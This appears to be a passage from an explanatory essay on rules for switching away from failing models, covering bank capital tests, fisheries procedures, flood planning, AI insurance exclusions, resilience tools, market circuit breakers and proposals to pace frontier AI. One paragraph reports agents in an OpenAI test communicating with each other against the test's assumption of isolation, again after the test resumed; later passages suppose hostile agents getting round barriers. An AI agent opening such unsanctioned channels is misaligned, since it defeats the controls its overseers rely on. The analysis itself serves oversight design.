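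A factor that fails is "non-modellable". The bank must remove it from its main model and hold separate capital for it, while the rest of the model stays in use. This rule is much more targeted than the bank-wide backtest, and it can take effect before anyone has lost money.

More detail also makes the price test harder to pass. A bank that splits interest rates into narrow bands of maturity can describe its holdings more accurately, but each band then contains fewer real prices. The Committee tells banks to weigh this trade-off when they design their models. Puy and colleagues found the same problem in detailed models generally, but under this rule it can cause a bank to fail the test.

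The other test, called profit and loss attribution, compares two calculations of the same day's result. The desk's pricing systems work out how much yesterday's holdings would have gained or lost at today's prices. The risk model does the same with its own, usually simpler, list of factors. Over 250 days, the bank then calculates two measures of agreement:

- The Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best by each method and measures how well the two rankings agree.
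- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two distributions. If the pricing systems show a loss of at least $1 million on 50 days and the risk model shows one on only 19, the gap at that point is 31/250, or 0.124.

A correlation below 0.70 or a gap above 0.12 puts the desk in the red zone, and the bank must then use the standard charge for everything the desk holds, which comes from a formula in the rules rather than the bank's own model. To get the model back, the desk must reach the green zone, with a correlation above 0.80 and a gap below 0.09, and have stayed within the exception limits for the past 12 months. Desks between the red and green thresholds keep their models but pay a surcharge. Because it is harder to return than to stay, a desk close to the boundary doesn't switch back and forth every quarter.

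Attribution can reveal a missing factor in an ordinary year, when a backtest may not. But a desk can also fail the attribution test because it has hedged. Suppose a model captures a risk with a standard deviation of $3 million a day and misses an independent one of $1 million. The rank correlation is about 0.94, which passes easily. The desk then hedges most of the first risk, reducing it to $0.5 million. Its total risk falls from $3.2 million to $1.1 million, but the correlation falls to 0.43 and the desk can no longer use its model. The model does miss most of the remaining risk, but whether that matters depends on how large that risk is, which a correlation doesn't measure.

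The Committee allows two exceptions, only in extraordinary circumstances. If severe stress hits several banks at once, supervisors may let desks keep using models that have failed, provided that the banks update them as fast as practicable. Supervisors may also keep treating a factor as modellable after trading in it has dried up, though this shouldn't lower the capital requirement. These exceptions protect markets from a rule that makes every bank retreat at once, but they also let supervisors suspend the rule when the models are least reliable.

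### Where the newer tests apply

According to the Basel Committee, the revised market-risk standards were in effect in just over 40% of its members' jurisdictions by 30 September 2026. Canada and Japan were early adopters. The largest trading centres have been slower, and some have softened the tests before using them.

The European Union's market-risk rules are due to start on 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in June, makes the attribution test a monitoring exercise until the end of 2029, so a desk that fails it can keep its model. The stated reasons are that desks had failed for causes that weren't necessarily faults in their models, and that other countries were not enforcing the test. The Commission said the changes would apply from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected.

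The same regulation cuts the price requirement from 24 to as few as two, but the bank must then assume that getting out of the position would take 250/n trading days, rounded up to the next standard period, where n is the number of real prices. With ten prices, that is 25 days, which rounds up to 40. A longer period means the bank must hold more capital. The penalty therefore grows as prices become scarcer, instead of applying in full to any factor with fewer than 24. This is arguably an improvement, since a factor with 23 prices is hardly less knowable than one with 24, but two prices a year are very little to base a model on.

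Britain has delayed its rules on internal models until 1 January 2028. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, proposed making attribution non-binding for three years and accepting 16 prices instead of 24 for less liquid factors. In March 2026 the United States proposed a new version of its rules that departs from the Basel standard and has no clear start date.

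Even so, few banks seem to want the models back. Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the European relief had done little to encourage their use by October. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect further reforms to increase model use only slightly, with a limited number of desks using them. A test strict enough to catch bad models can also make good ones not worth the trouble. And a rule fixed in advance holds only as long as competing countries are willing to keep it.

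### The end of operational-risk models

The Committee entirely stopped allowing banks to use their own models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar events. The second Basel rules had let banks with permission estimate this risk themselves, and required them to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000.

Backtesting could not check such a figure, because a bank with ten years of records has only a 1% chance of having had even one year that bad. Banks made up for the missing data with different statistical assumptions, scenarios and outside data. In its 2016 consultation on a replacement, the Committee said the complexity of the approach and the wide range of modelling practices had made capital figures hard to compare and weakened confidence in them. The reforms of December 2017 removed the option.

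The replacement starts from a measure of the bank's income, called the business indicator. The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion starts at 0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = €0.27 billion. Past losses then adjust the figure through the multiplier

ln(e − 1 + (15L/B)^0.8),

where L is the average annual loss over ten years and B is the starting charge. If losses average €18 million, 15L equals B and the multiplier is 1. If they average €36 million, it is 1.24, and the charge rises to €335 million. National regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1 and ignore the losses.

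The formula does not try to forecast disasters, so when a bank enters a dangerous new line of business, its charge rises only as its income or losses grow. The advantage is that two banks with the same accounts face the same charge, and neither can lower it by choosing a more favorable model. The revised operational-risk standards are now in effect in around 85% of member jurisdictions, about twice the share for the market-risk standards.

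A committee made this decision after years of disagreement, without a fixed trigger. That may be typical, because where harmful events are too rare for a backtest, the loss record is unlikely to set off an automatic switch.

### Exceptional circumstances in fisheries

Managers kept using the northern cod assessments to set quotas while the assessments were failing. Many fisheries have since adopted management procedures, which fix in advance the data that scientists will collect and the formula that turns those data into a quota. For example, a formula might change next year's quota by half the percentage change in a survey's estimate of the stock.

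Scientists choose the formula by testing each candidate on many simulated fish populations, with different birth rates, death rates and survey errors, over decades of simulated fishing. A good formula keeps the stock safe in most of these simulations, including ones where the data it uses are misleading. This is a routine use of robust decision making, in which nobody has to agree on which simulation is correct.

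The simulations cover only what scientists thought to include, so procedures usually come with a list of exceptional circumstances that allow managers to depart from the formula. The international Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna gives examples including survey results or a run of recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock) outside the range tested, important new knowledge of the species, and missing data. Its scientists check for such circumstances every year. If they find one, they assess how serious it is and advise whether to change the quota, revise the procedure or carry on.

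The same commission had already learned why it needed such a clause. In 2005 it chose a procedure after several years of simulation work. In 2006, reviews of the Japanese market pointed to large unreported catches going back many years, so the catch records and catch rates behind the procedure were unreliable. The commission shelved the procedure before using it to set any quotas, and adopted a new one only in 2011. It acted on evidence that an assumption behind all the simulations was false, rather than in response to a collapse or a bad forecast.

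This kind of trigger also produces false alarms. If a survey result should fall within the tested range in 95% of years, there is a 40% chance that it will fall outside at least once in ten years by luck alone. With two independent surveys, the chance is 64%. So it makes sense that an exceptional circumstance leads first to a review by scientists rather than straight to a closed fishery. The weakness is that the people who decide how to respond have quotas to defend and may fail to act on a warning, as Canada's government did with its cod in 1989.

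### Triggers that allow for building time

Flood planners face a different problem because their fallback can take decades to build. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) proposed a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners map which measures could follow one another and find the conditions under which each would stop meeting its purpose. They then choose signposts (quantities to monitor) and triggers (the values at which the next measure should start).

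The trigger has to come well before the limit. Suppose a barrier can cope with 60 cm of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea might rise by 15 mm a year, it could rise 30 cm during construction, so work should start when the rise reaches 30 cm. The new barrier will be ready 40 years early if the sea then rises by only 5 mm a year, and five years late if it rises by 20 mm a year. Planners don't need to know when the sea will reach 60 cm, but they still need a reasonable upper bound on how fast it will rise over the 20 years of construction.

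*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) discusses how to choose the signals. A good signal is measurable, timely and reliable. It must also convince decision makers and reach the institution that has to act.

Timeliness and reliability often conflict, as in the Basel backtest, and the choice of signpost can matter more than the choice of threshold. Say that annual average sea level varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 cm. With n years of independent data, the standard error of the estimated trend is

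3 × √(12/n³) cm a year.

After ten years this is 3.3 mm a year, which is small enough to tell a rise of 5 mm a year from one of 15. If planners instead counted disastrous river floods, and the yearly chance of one had doubled from 1% to 2%, they might still be unable to tell after 50 years, because the chance of seeing at least one flood in that time is 39% at the old rate and 64% at the new one.

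London's plan for the Thames estuary uses this approach. The Environment Agency monitors indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan periodically. After the 2023 review, the agency decided that the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier should be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than planned. Adaptive plans can fail if nobody pays for the monitoring or protects the land that later measures will need.

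### Insurers and AI

An insurer that refuses to cover a risk may also appear to have stopped relying on a model of it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

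One explanation is that the risk is hard to price. Insurers have few past claims, the technology changes quickly, and courts haven't settled who is liable when an agent causes a loss. But an insurer might refuse even a risk it could price perfectly if many claims could come at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million, and $130 million would almost always be enough. If one fault in a shared AI model would hit all the companies together, the expected payment is still $100 million and the probability is known just as well, but there is a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon gave much the same explanation to the *Financial Times*, contrasting one large loss with an AI failure that causes 10,000 losses at once.

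An insurer may also exclude AI from a general policy so that it can sell the cover separately for an extra premium, or ask the customer for better controls first. Or it may just want clear wording, so that a court doesn't find AI cover in a policy written without AI in mind. Some insurers do sell specialized cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025.

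The terms of such policies are better evidence of insurers' concerns than the exclusions are. If insurers cover single failures at moderate prices but cap the total payout for a shared fault, they are probably worried about correlation. If quotes for the same company differ several-fold, the more likely concern is uncertainty about the probability of a loss. A regulator can learn from an exclusion alone that someone else will bear the loss, but not why the insurer declined to cover it.

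### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What people observe | Who decides | Fallback | How the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-wide backtest | Days with losses above VaR | Supervisor, guided by fixed zones | More capital, or no model | Fewer exceptions in the latest 250 days |
| Desk tests | Exceptions, and agreement between two profit calculations | Fixed thresholds | Standard charge | Green attribution result and a year within the exception limits |
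| Price test | Number of real prices | Fixed count | Separate capital for that factor | Enough new prices |
| Operational risk | Differences between banks' methods and results | Basel Committee | Standard formula | It doesn't |
| Fisheries | Data or knowledge outside the tested range | Scientists advise, managers decide | Changed quota or revised procedure | Review, with new simulations if needed |
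| Flood pathways | A signpost passing its trigger | Public authority | Next measure on the pathway | Planners revise the pathway |
| AI exclusions | No published trigger | Each insurer | Customer bears the loss or buys separate cover | Insurer's choice at renewal |

The fixed rules are quick and hard to dispute, but they can be triggered by sound models and can miss unusual faults. Rules that call for judgement can catch those faults but are easier to ignore. A sensible combination starts with an automatic step that does little harm if mistaken, such as a surcharge, and requires a review before anything drastic. None of the fallbacks needs a new forecast from the failed model, but the standard bank charges include their own assumptions and can also be wrong.

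### Copying the rules for AI agents

An operator can backtest a model's everyday forecasts, even though nobody can backtest the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the imaginary market for purchasing agents, the operator could use the model to forecast a limit that the number of late deliveries should have only a 10% chance of exceeding in any hour. It would then check 100 hours, spaced far enough apart to be roughly independent, and stop relying on the model if 15 or more exceeded the limit. A correct model would fail this test 7% of the time, and a model whose limit was exceeded 20% of the time would pass it 8% of the time. Both error rates are lower than the Basel test's. The operator could also finish in weeks, which matters because a test that takes a year is useless if the agents change every month.

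Failing the test is a reason to impose spending caps, but passing should not be enough to remove them because, as with VaR, a pass would show little about disasters.

The price test may be the easiest to copy. A regulator could bar a company from modelling how two types of agent interact until the company has, say, 24 recent observations of them interacting. Simulated interactions wouldn't count, just as a bank's own valuations don't. With ten types, there are 45 pairs plus ten cases in which agents of the same type deal with each other, so the company would need at least 1,320 observations. Updating one type would void the observations for ten of these 55 combinations, and the company would need 240 new ones. Until it had them, the updated agents would trade under a low cap while the others traded as before. The number 24 is arbitrary here, as it largely is in banking, and observing pairs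 would miss effects that appear only in large groups.

Attribution would compare a simulation's account of each day with the market's records. It could expose a missing link, such as a shared supplier, before that link caused an accident. As with hedging, tight caps would leave little variation for the simulation to explain, so a safe market might fail the test. The operator should therefore also check the size of the unexplained part.

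For catastrophes, the fisheries rule is the most useful, because a broken assumption can trigger it before any harm occurs. An operator could list the assumptions behind its risk assessment, such as the number of agents, the tools they can use, the software version and whether they can communicate. OpenAI's test was based on the assumption that its agents worked alone. A rule written beforehand could have required stopping the test at any sign of communication between them. The alert of 27 June 2026 would then have been enough to stop it, without anyone having to estimate the chance of an attack on Hugging Face. Harmless alerts would also have stopped the test, and it is unknown how much disruption that would have caused.

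It would also have needed a condition for restarting, since the agents were communicating again a day after OpenAI resumed the test. A desk that loses its model has to pass its tests again before getting it back. Similarly, OpenAI might have resumed the test only after a separate team had tried and failed to get messages between agents.

Flood planning also accounts for lead time, which is how long a response takes to prepare. If a monitoring system takes six months to build and the number of agents in a market doubles every three months, an operator that needs the system by the time there are 4,000 agents has to start building it when there are 1,000. Spending caps and automatic halts take less time to put in place, provided they have already been built and tested.

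A company could get around most of these tests by making its forecast ranges so wide that no outcome counts as an exception. Banks have less reason to do this because a higher VaR requires them to hold more capital every day, though they are also penalized for exceptions if they understate their risk. An AI operator would face a similar tradeoff if the regulator based its spending caps on the upper end of its own forecast.

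## Resilience-based governance: what it does and where it fails

The fallback in a switching rule has to limit damage without relying on the model it replaces. Most such fallbacks are forms of resilience, a word people use for two different properties.

### Persistence and speed of return

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) defines stability as how quickly and smoothly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience as how much disturbance it can absorb and still persist.

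One of Holling's examples is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar in the forests of eastern Canada. It is rare for decades, then multiplies and kills most of the mature balsam firs. Between outbreaks, the firs crowd the spruce and birch, which survive because the outbreaks give them room. The forest never stays near an equilibrium for long, so it is unstable in Holling's sense, but it has persisted for centuries.

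The tipping-point model from the ecology section, dX/dt = −b(X² − α), shows that one of the two properties can change without the other. The system's recovery rate is 2b√α, and a sudden shock tips it over if X falls by more than 2√α. Doubling b therefore doubles the recovery rate but doesn't increase the size of shock the system can survive. An operator who times how quickly a market recovers from a small batch of extra orders is measuring Holling's stability, not his resilience.

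Holling thought that managers who aim for resilience need to keep options open, preserve variety and expect to be surprised, and that they can do this without precise predictions.

### Tools that work without a probability

Spare capacity is the simplest tool. If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity, any three can fail and the other seven can carry the whole load. If they run at 95% and one fails, the other nine would have to run at 106%, and the overload may make them fail too. The arithmetic is the same whether a flood, an attack or a bad update caused the failure.

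Separating a system into modules limits how far a failure can spread. If a company divides 1,000 agents into ten isolated groups of 100, a fault that starts in one group can affect at most 100 agents. But the isolation also prevents a group with spare capacity from helping one that is short of it.

Diversity helps when a fault affects only one kind of component. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while machines running other operating systems were unaffected. But diversity doesn't protect against a weakness that all components share, such as the agents' common risk rules in Kohli's simulated stock market.

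Automatic halts stop activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. They interrupt the loop in which each agent reacts to the one before it and give people time to find out what is happening. Reserves of cash or supplies let an organization keep operating while something else is broken.

Practising recovery shortens disruptions. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. She also points to Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme as an example of one institution taking over another's basic functions. A recovery plan is itself a forecast, and drills test it. If an outage costs $1 million an hour, and a drill shows that recovery takes 48 hours instead of the planned six, the firm learns before an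 outage that its plan underestimated the loss by $42 million.

None of these tools needs a probability in order to work, but someone still has to decide how much of each to buy.

### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed making such choices through robust decision making, which looks for options that do tolerably well across many possible futures instead of the best option for the most likely one. A hypothetical hospital that depends on oxygen deliveries scheduled by software agents can illustrate the steps.

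Planners begin by listing the options, the uncertainties and what counts as failure. Here the options are to keep two or five days of oxygen in reserve. The planners don't know how long a disruption might last or what share of deliveries it would stop. The hospital runs out if

days of disruption × share of deliveries stopped > days of reserve.

They then test each option in 100 scenarios, which combine disruptions of one to ten days with the loss of 10% to 100% of deliveries, in steps of 10%. The two-day reserve fails in 54 scenarios and the five-day reserve in 19. These counts are not probabilities, because the scenarios may not be equally likely.

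Next, the planners look for what the failures have in common. All 19 failures of the five-day reserve involve a disruption of at least six days that stops at least 60% of deliveries. Real studies use statistical software for this step. RAND researchers working with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier east of Los Angeles, found that its plan failed mainly when the climate became drier, water imports fell and less rain soaked into the ground.

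Finally, the planners design a way to address the weakness they have found. A second oxygen supplier that could always make half of the deliveries would eliminate all 19 failures. Suppose it costs $1 million a year and running out would cost $40 million. The planners don't need to consider probability until this step, and then only to judge whether the chance of a long, severe disruption is above 2.5% a year, which would make the second supplier worthwhile.

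Robust decision making still depends on a model to generate the scenarios. The hospital's model assumes that patients use oxygen at the normal rate. If an epidemic doubled that rate, the five-day reserve would run out in five days even if every delivery arrived. None of the 100 scenarios includes this increase. Like threshold analysis, robust decision making can't reveal a cause that is missing from its model.

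### Wildavsky's conditions for choosing

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked in *Searching for Safety* (1988) when a society should prevent dangers and when it should rely on recovering from them. He called the first strategy anticipation and argued that societies overuse it, because most of the dangers people fear never occur, and money spent on preventing them can't be spent on the ones that do. A rule that forbids anything new until someone proves it safe also blocks safety improvements that people could have found by trial and error. Wildavsky preferred to build general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and the ability to organize, which people can use against almost any danger.

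He did not reject anticipation altogether. His recommendation depends on how predictable the danger is and on how much people know about what to do:

| | Little knowledge of what to do | Good knowledge of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable danger** | More resilience, less anticipation | Anticipation |
| **Unpredictable danger** | Resilience | More resilience, less anticipation |

Vaccination against a familiar disease belongs in the top right, because doctors know that the disease will return and that the vaccine works. If either kind of knowledge is missing, a specific defence is likely to be wasted.

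In a hypothetical example, an operator can afford either ten specific defences, each completely preventing one kind of accident, or a repair crew that reduces the damage from any accident by 60%. If there are 12 equally likely and equally harmful kinds of accident, the defences avert 83% of the damage and are the better choice. If there are 25, they avert only 40%. The two options are about equal at 16 or 17 kinds. If a fifth of accidents follow paths that nobody has listed, even defences against every listed kind could avert no more than about 80% of the damage.

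The grid doesn't include the size of the harm, which matters because trial and error can improve safety only if people survive the errors and can learn from them.

### The case for a shift in AI governance

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI often falls in the unpredictable part of such a grid. AI systems use one another's outputs, connect to other infrastructure and sometimes gain abilities that their developers didn't foresee. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. Kolt and colleagues think this definition largely misses harms that cascade unpredictably.

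Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, that they revise their rules as conditions change, and that they require less evidence before acting when a harm could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results or for a study of the exact probability of harm. Kolt and colleagues compare this to closing borders early in a pandemic, when officials can achieve the most despite knowing the least.

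The threshold is lower because the damage from delay often compounds, while the burden of early action grows by a fixed amount each day. Suppose a fault has done one unit of damage and the total doubles every day. Waiting a week for final results would let it grow to 128 units. Extra safeguards with a burden equal to one unit of damage a day would add up to seven over the same week. If they would stop the spread completely, they are worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real is above 7/127, or about 5.5%. But if the damage grew by only 10% a day, a week's delay would add less than one unit, and the safeguards would not be worthwhile even if the fault were certain.

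The regulator thus needs less evidence about how likely the harm is, but needs to estimate how fast it would spread. Kolt and colleagues suggest judging this from how closely an AI system is connected to other systems and whether feedback loops are likely. They leave numerical thresholds for particular settings to future work.

They also prefer open-ended standards to rules that specify exactly what evidence will trigger action, because nobody can list every contingency. Such standards conflict with the fixed switching rules used in banking and leave regulators free to ignore a warning, as Canada did with its cod fishery.

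Paz (2025) makes a more radical criticism in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that rules based on risk categories give companies a reason to redesign or relabel their products, which may move harm to places where regulators aren't looking. For example, a lender might avoid the rules for automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention in a system that will react to it. They would map who influences whom, simulate the rule to find unintended effects rather than to predict outcomes, and revise it after seeing how people respond.

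Resilience measures can displace harm in the same way. If a regulator caps spending at $1,000 per agent, a company can divide a $10,000 order among ten agents. The amount of harm displaced will differ from rule to rule, so Paz's argument is a reason to monitor how companies respond, but it doesn't show that risk categories always fail.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a case for resilience that depends less on the mathematics of complex systems. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society can't rely only on making models behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say that it "must become central". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already recommended building up society's ability to adapt alongside controls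 on the models themselves.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* presents resilience as an alternative to drastic restrictions on AI, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

### What the system has to withstand

Seth Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, disputes the idea that resilience is inherently better suited than risk analysis to poorly understood threats. If people knew nothing about a threat, they could neither estimate its probability nor prepare for it. In practice they nearly always know something, and both approaches can use it. During the Black Death, the Venetians didn't know about bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading the disease, so they quarantined incoming ships. Baum counts that as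 both risk management and resilience. He accepts that risk analysts sometimes study one component at a time or neglect unlikely catastrophes, but considers these mistakes in practice that resilience planners can make too.

The Fukushima nuclear accident shows how a safeguard can depend on a forecast, in this case an estimate of the largest tsunami. The plant's backup generators were meant to work whatever had cut off the normal supply, but many of them, and much of the equipment that distributed their power, were in basements. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded a site designed for one of less than 6 metres, and three reactors melted down. Diversity and separation saved two other reactors, which operators cooled using a single air-cooled generator that kept running in a separate building.

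Breeden's proposals also include a forecast. She wants financial authorities to assign a higher likelihood to disruption that hits many firms at once, and to run stress tests for it. A firm that prepared only for its own failure might plan to rely on a competitor that is also out of action.

### Trading halts in the United States and China

Trading halts are a good test of resilience because they apply whatever the cause of a fall and give regulators a detailed record of what happens next. Breeden asks, as a research question rather than a policy proposal, whether markets with AI agents need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work, but she warns that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank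 for International Settlements to simulate which features of agents' design make them follow one another.

Since 2013, US stock exchanges have paused all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. They close for the day if it reaches 20%. The 7% limit stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic spread, but no day's fall reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and found little sign that investors had rushed to sell before a halt.

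The halts did not stop the market from falling. On 16 March trading halted almost as soon as it opened, and the index still finished the day down 12%. It reached its lowest point on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many bonds as necessary. The halts may have kept trading orderly, but we can't know how the month would have gone without them.

China introduced its own scheme in January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about seven minutes. On 7 January the index reached both limits after about 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the scheme that night, after four days of use.

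The small gap between the limits probably explains much of the difference. After the first pause, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the market would have to fall another six points to trigger the next pause, which would last only 15 minutes. China's regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it suspended the scheme. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

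China's limits were also too tight for its market. Daily returns on the CSI 300 had a standard deviation of about 2.5% in 2015, so a 5% fall was only two standard deviations. The S&P 500 had a standard deviation of about 0.8% in 2019, so a 7% fall was almost nine.

Investors may also have sold because they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire on 8 January and wanted to sell first. The market rose the day after the suspension but fell about 5% the following Monday, so the scheme had not caused the whole decline.

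A regulator can therefore install a halt without predicting what will start a crash, but it does need to predict how large ordinary price movements will be and how traders will respond to the halt. The second prediction is harder when the traders are AI agents. Agents that learn where the limit is might race one another to sell before the price reaches it. If the same agents are also the main buyers, switching them off could remove the buyers just when sellers need them, much as many shares lost their buyers in the Flash Crash. A regulator could test several limits in simulation before choosing one, and should treat the choice as provisional until it has seen how real agents respond.

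### When nothing is left to recover

Recovery is impossible if a catastrophe destroys the system that would have to recover. Baum argues that if humanity faced an AI or extraterrestrials vastly more powerful than itself, it could do little to become more resilient and would do better to reduce the probability of the encounter. This weakens the case for relying on resilience against the dangers that are hardest to predict, because some of them may also be the hardest to survive.

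A society that faces a 1% risk of an unrecoverable disaster each year has a 61% chance of avoiding one for 50 years. Halving the yearly risk would raise that chance to 78%, but recovering faster from lesser disasters would not change it.

Resilience can still help at an earlier stage, if the catastrophe has to pass through steps people could interrupt. Separate networks might stop hostile agents from spreading, and backups might deny them control of essential services. But a planner who relies on these barriers is predicting that agents more capable than any previous opponent won't get around them.

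### Restriction and delay

A government that can neither estimate a harm nor recover from it can still forbid or postpone the activity. Economists have long recognized that waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more.

Suppose that releasing a hypothetical AI system would bring benefits of 100 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 2,000 if it isn't, and that the chance it is unsafe is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −5, so a permanent ban, with a value of 0, is slightly better. If a year's delay would reduce the benefits from 100 to 90 but reveal for certain whether the system is safe, then waiting and releasing it only if safe has an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.

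If nobody learns anything or builds any safeguards during the year, the delay achieves nothing. It would also be unnecessary if resilience measures could cut the loss from 2,000 to 100, because releasing the system immediately would then be worth 90, more than waiting. Delay is most useful when the harm is irreversible and people have a definite use for the time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives that kind of reason for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

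*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the proposed speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggests giving the government power to block the training or release of a model. He rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has large benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

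Anthropic has started with shorter delays of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. These purposes are specific, but outsiders would need to see the results to judge whether six weeks was enough.

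David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that the rules would be unworkable for the many small models that businesses customize. Fixed costs could plausibly favor large companies, since a $20 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales but 20% for one with $100 million.

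Dave Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern about the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) instead criticizes Anthropic's safety practices, finding even the best of them "woefully inadequate".

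Some details of the plan count against the charge of capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably prefer a single, lenient national rule. But a leading company could sincerely want slower progress and still benefit from costs that keep others out.

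VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove. This partly answers Sacks but makes the rule harder to design. Exempting small models may shift dangerous work to them, as Paz would predict, but covering them all would impose the costs Sacks describes on small companies.

A capability threshold would avoid some of this difficulty, because the delay wouldn't apply to a start-up whose models were far from the frontier. But it would also replace one forecast with another, since someone would have to measure whether a new model was capable enough to need the delay. Companies that benefit from a low score shouldn't be the only ones measuring. If the government paid for independent evaluators, smaller companies could also avoid some of the fixed cost.
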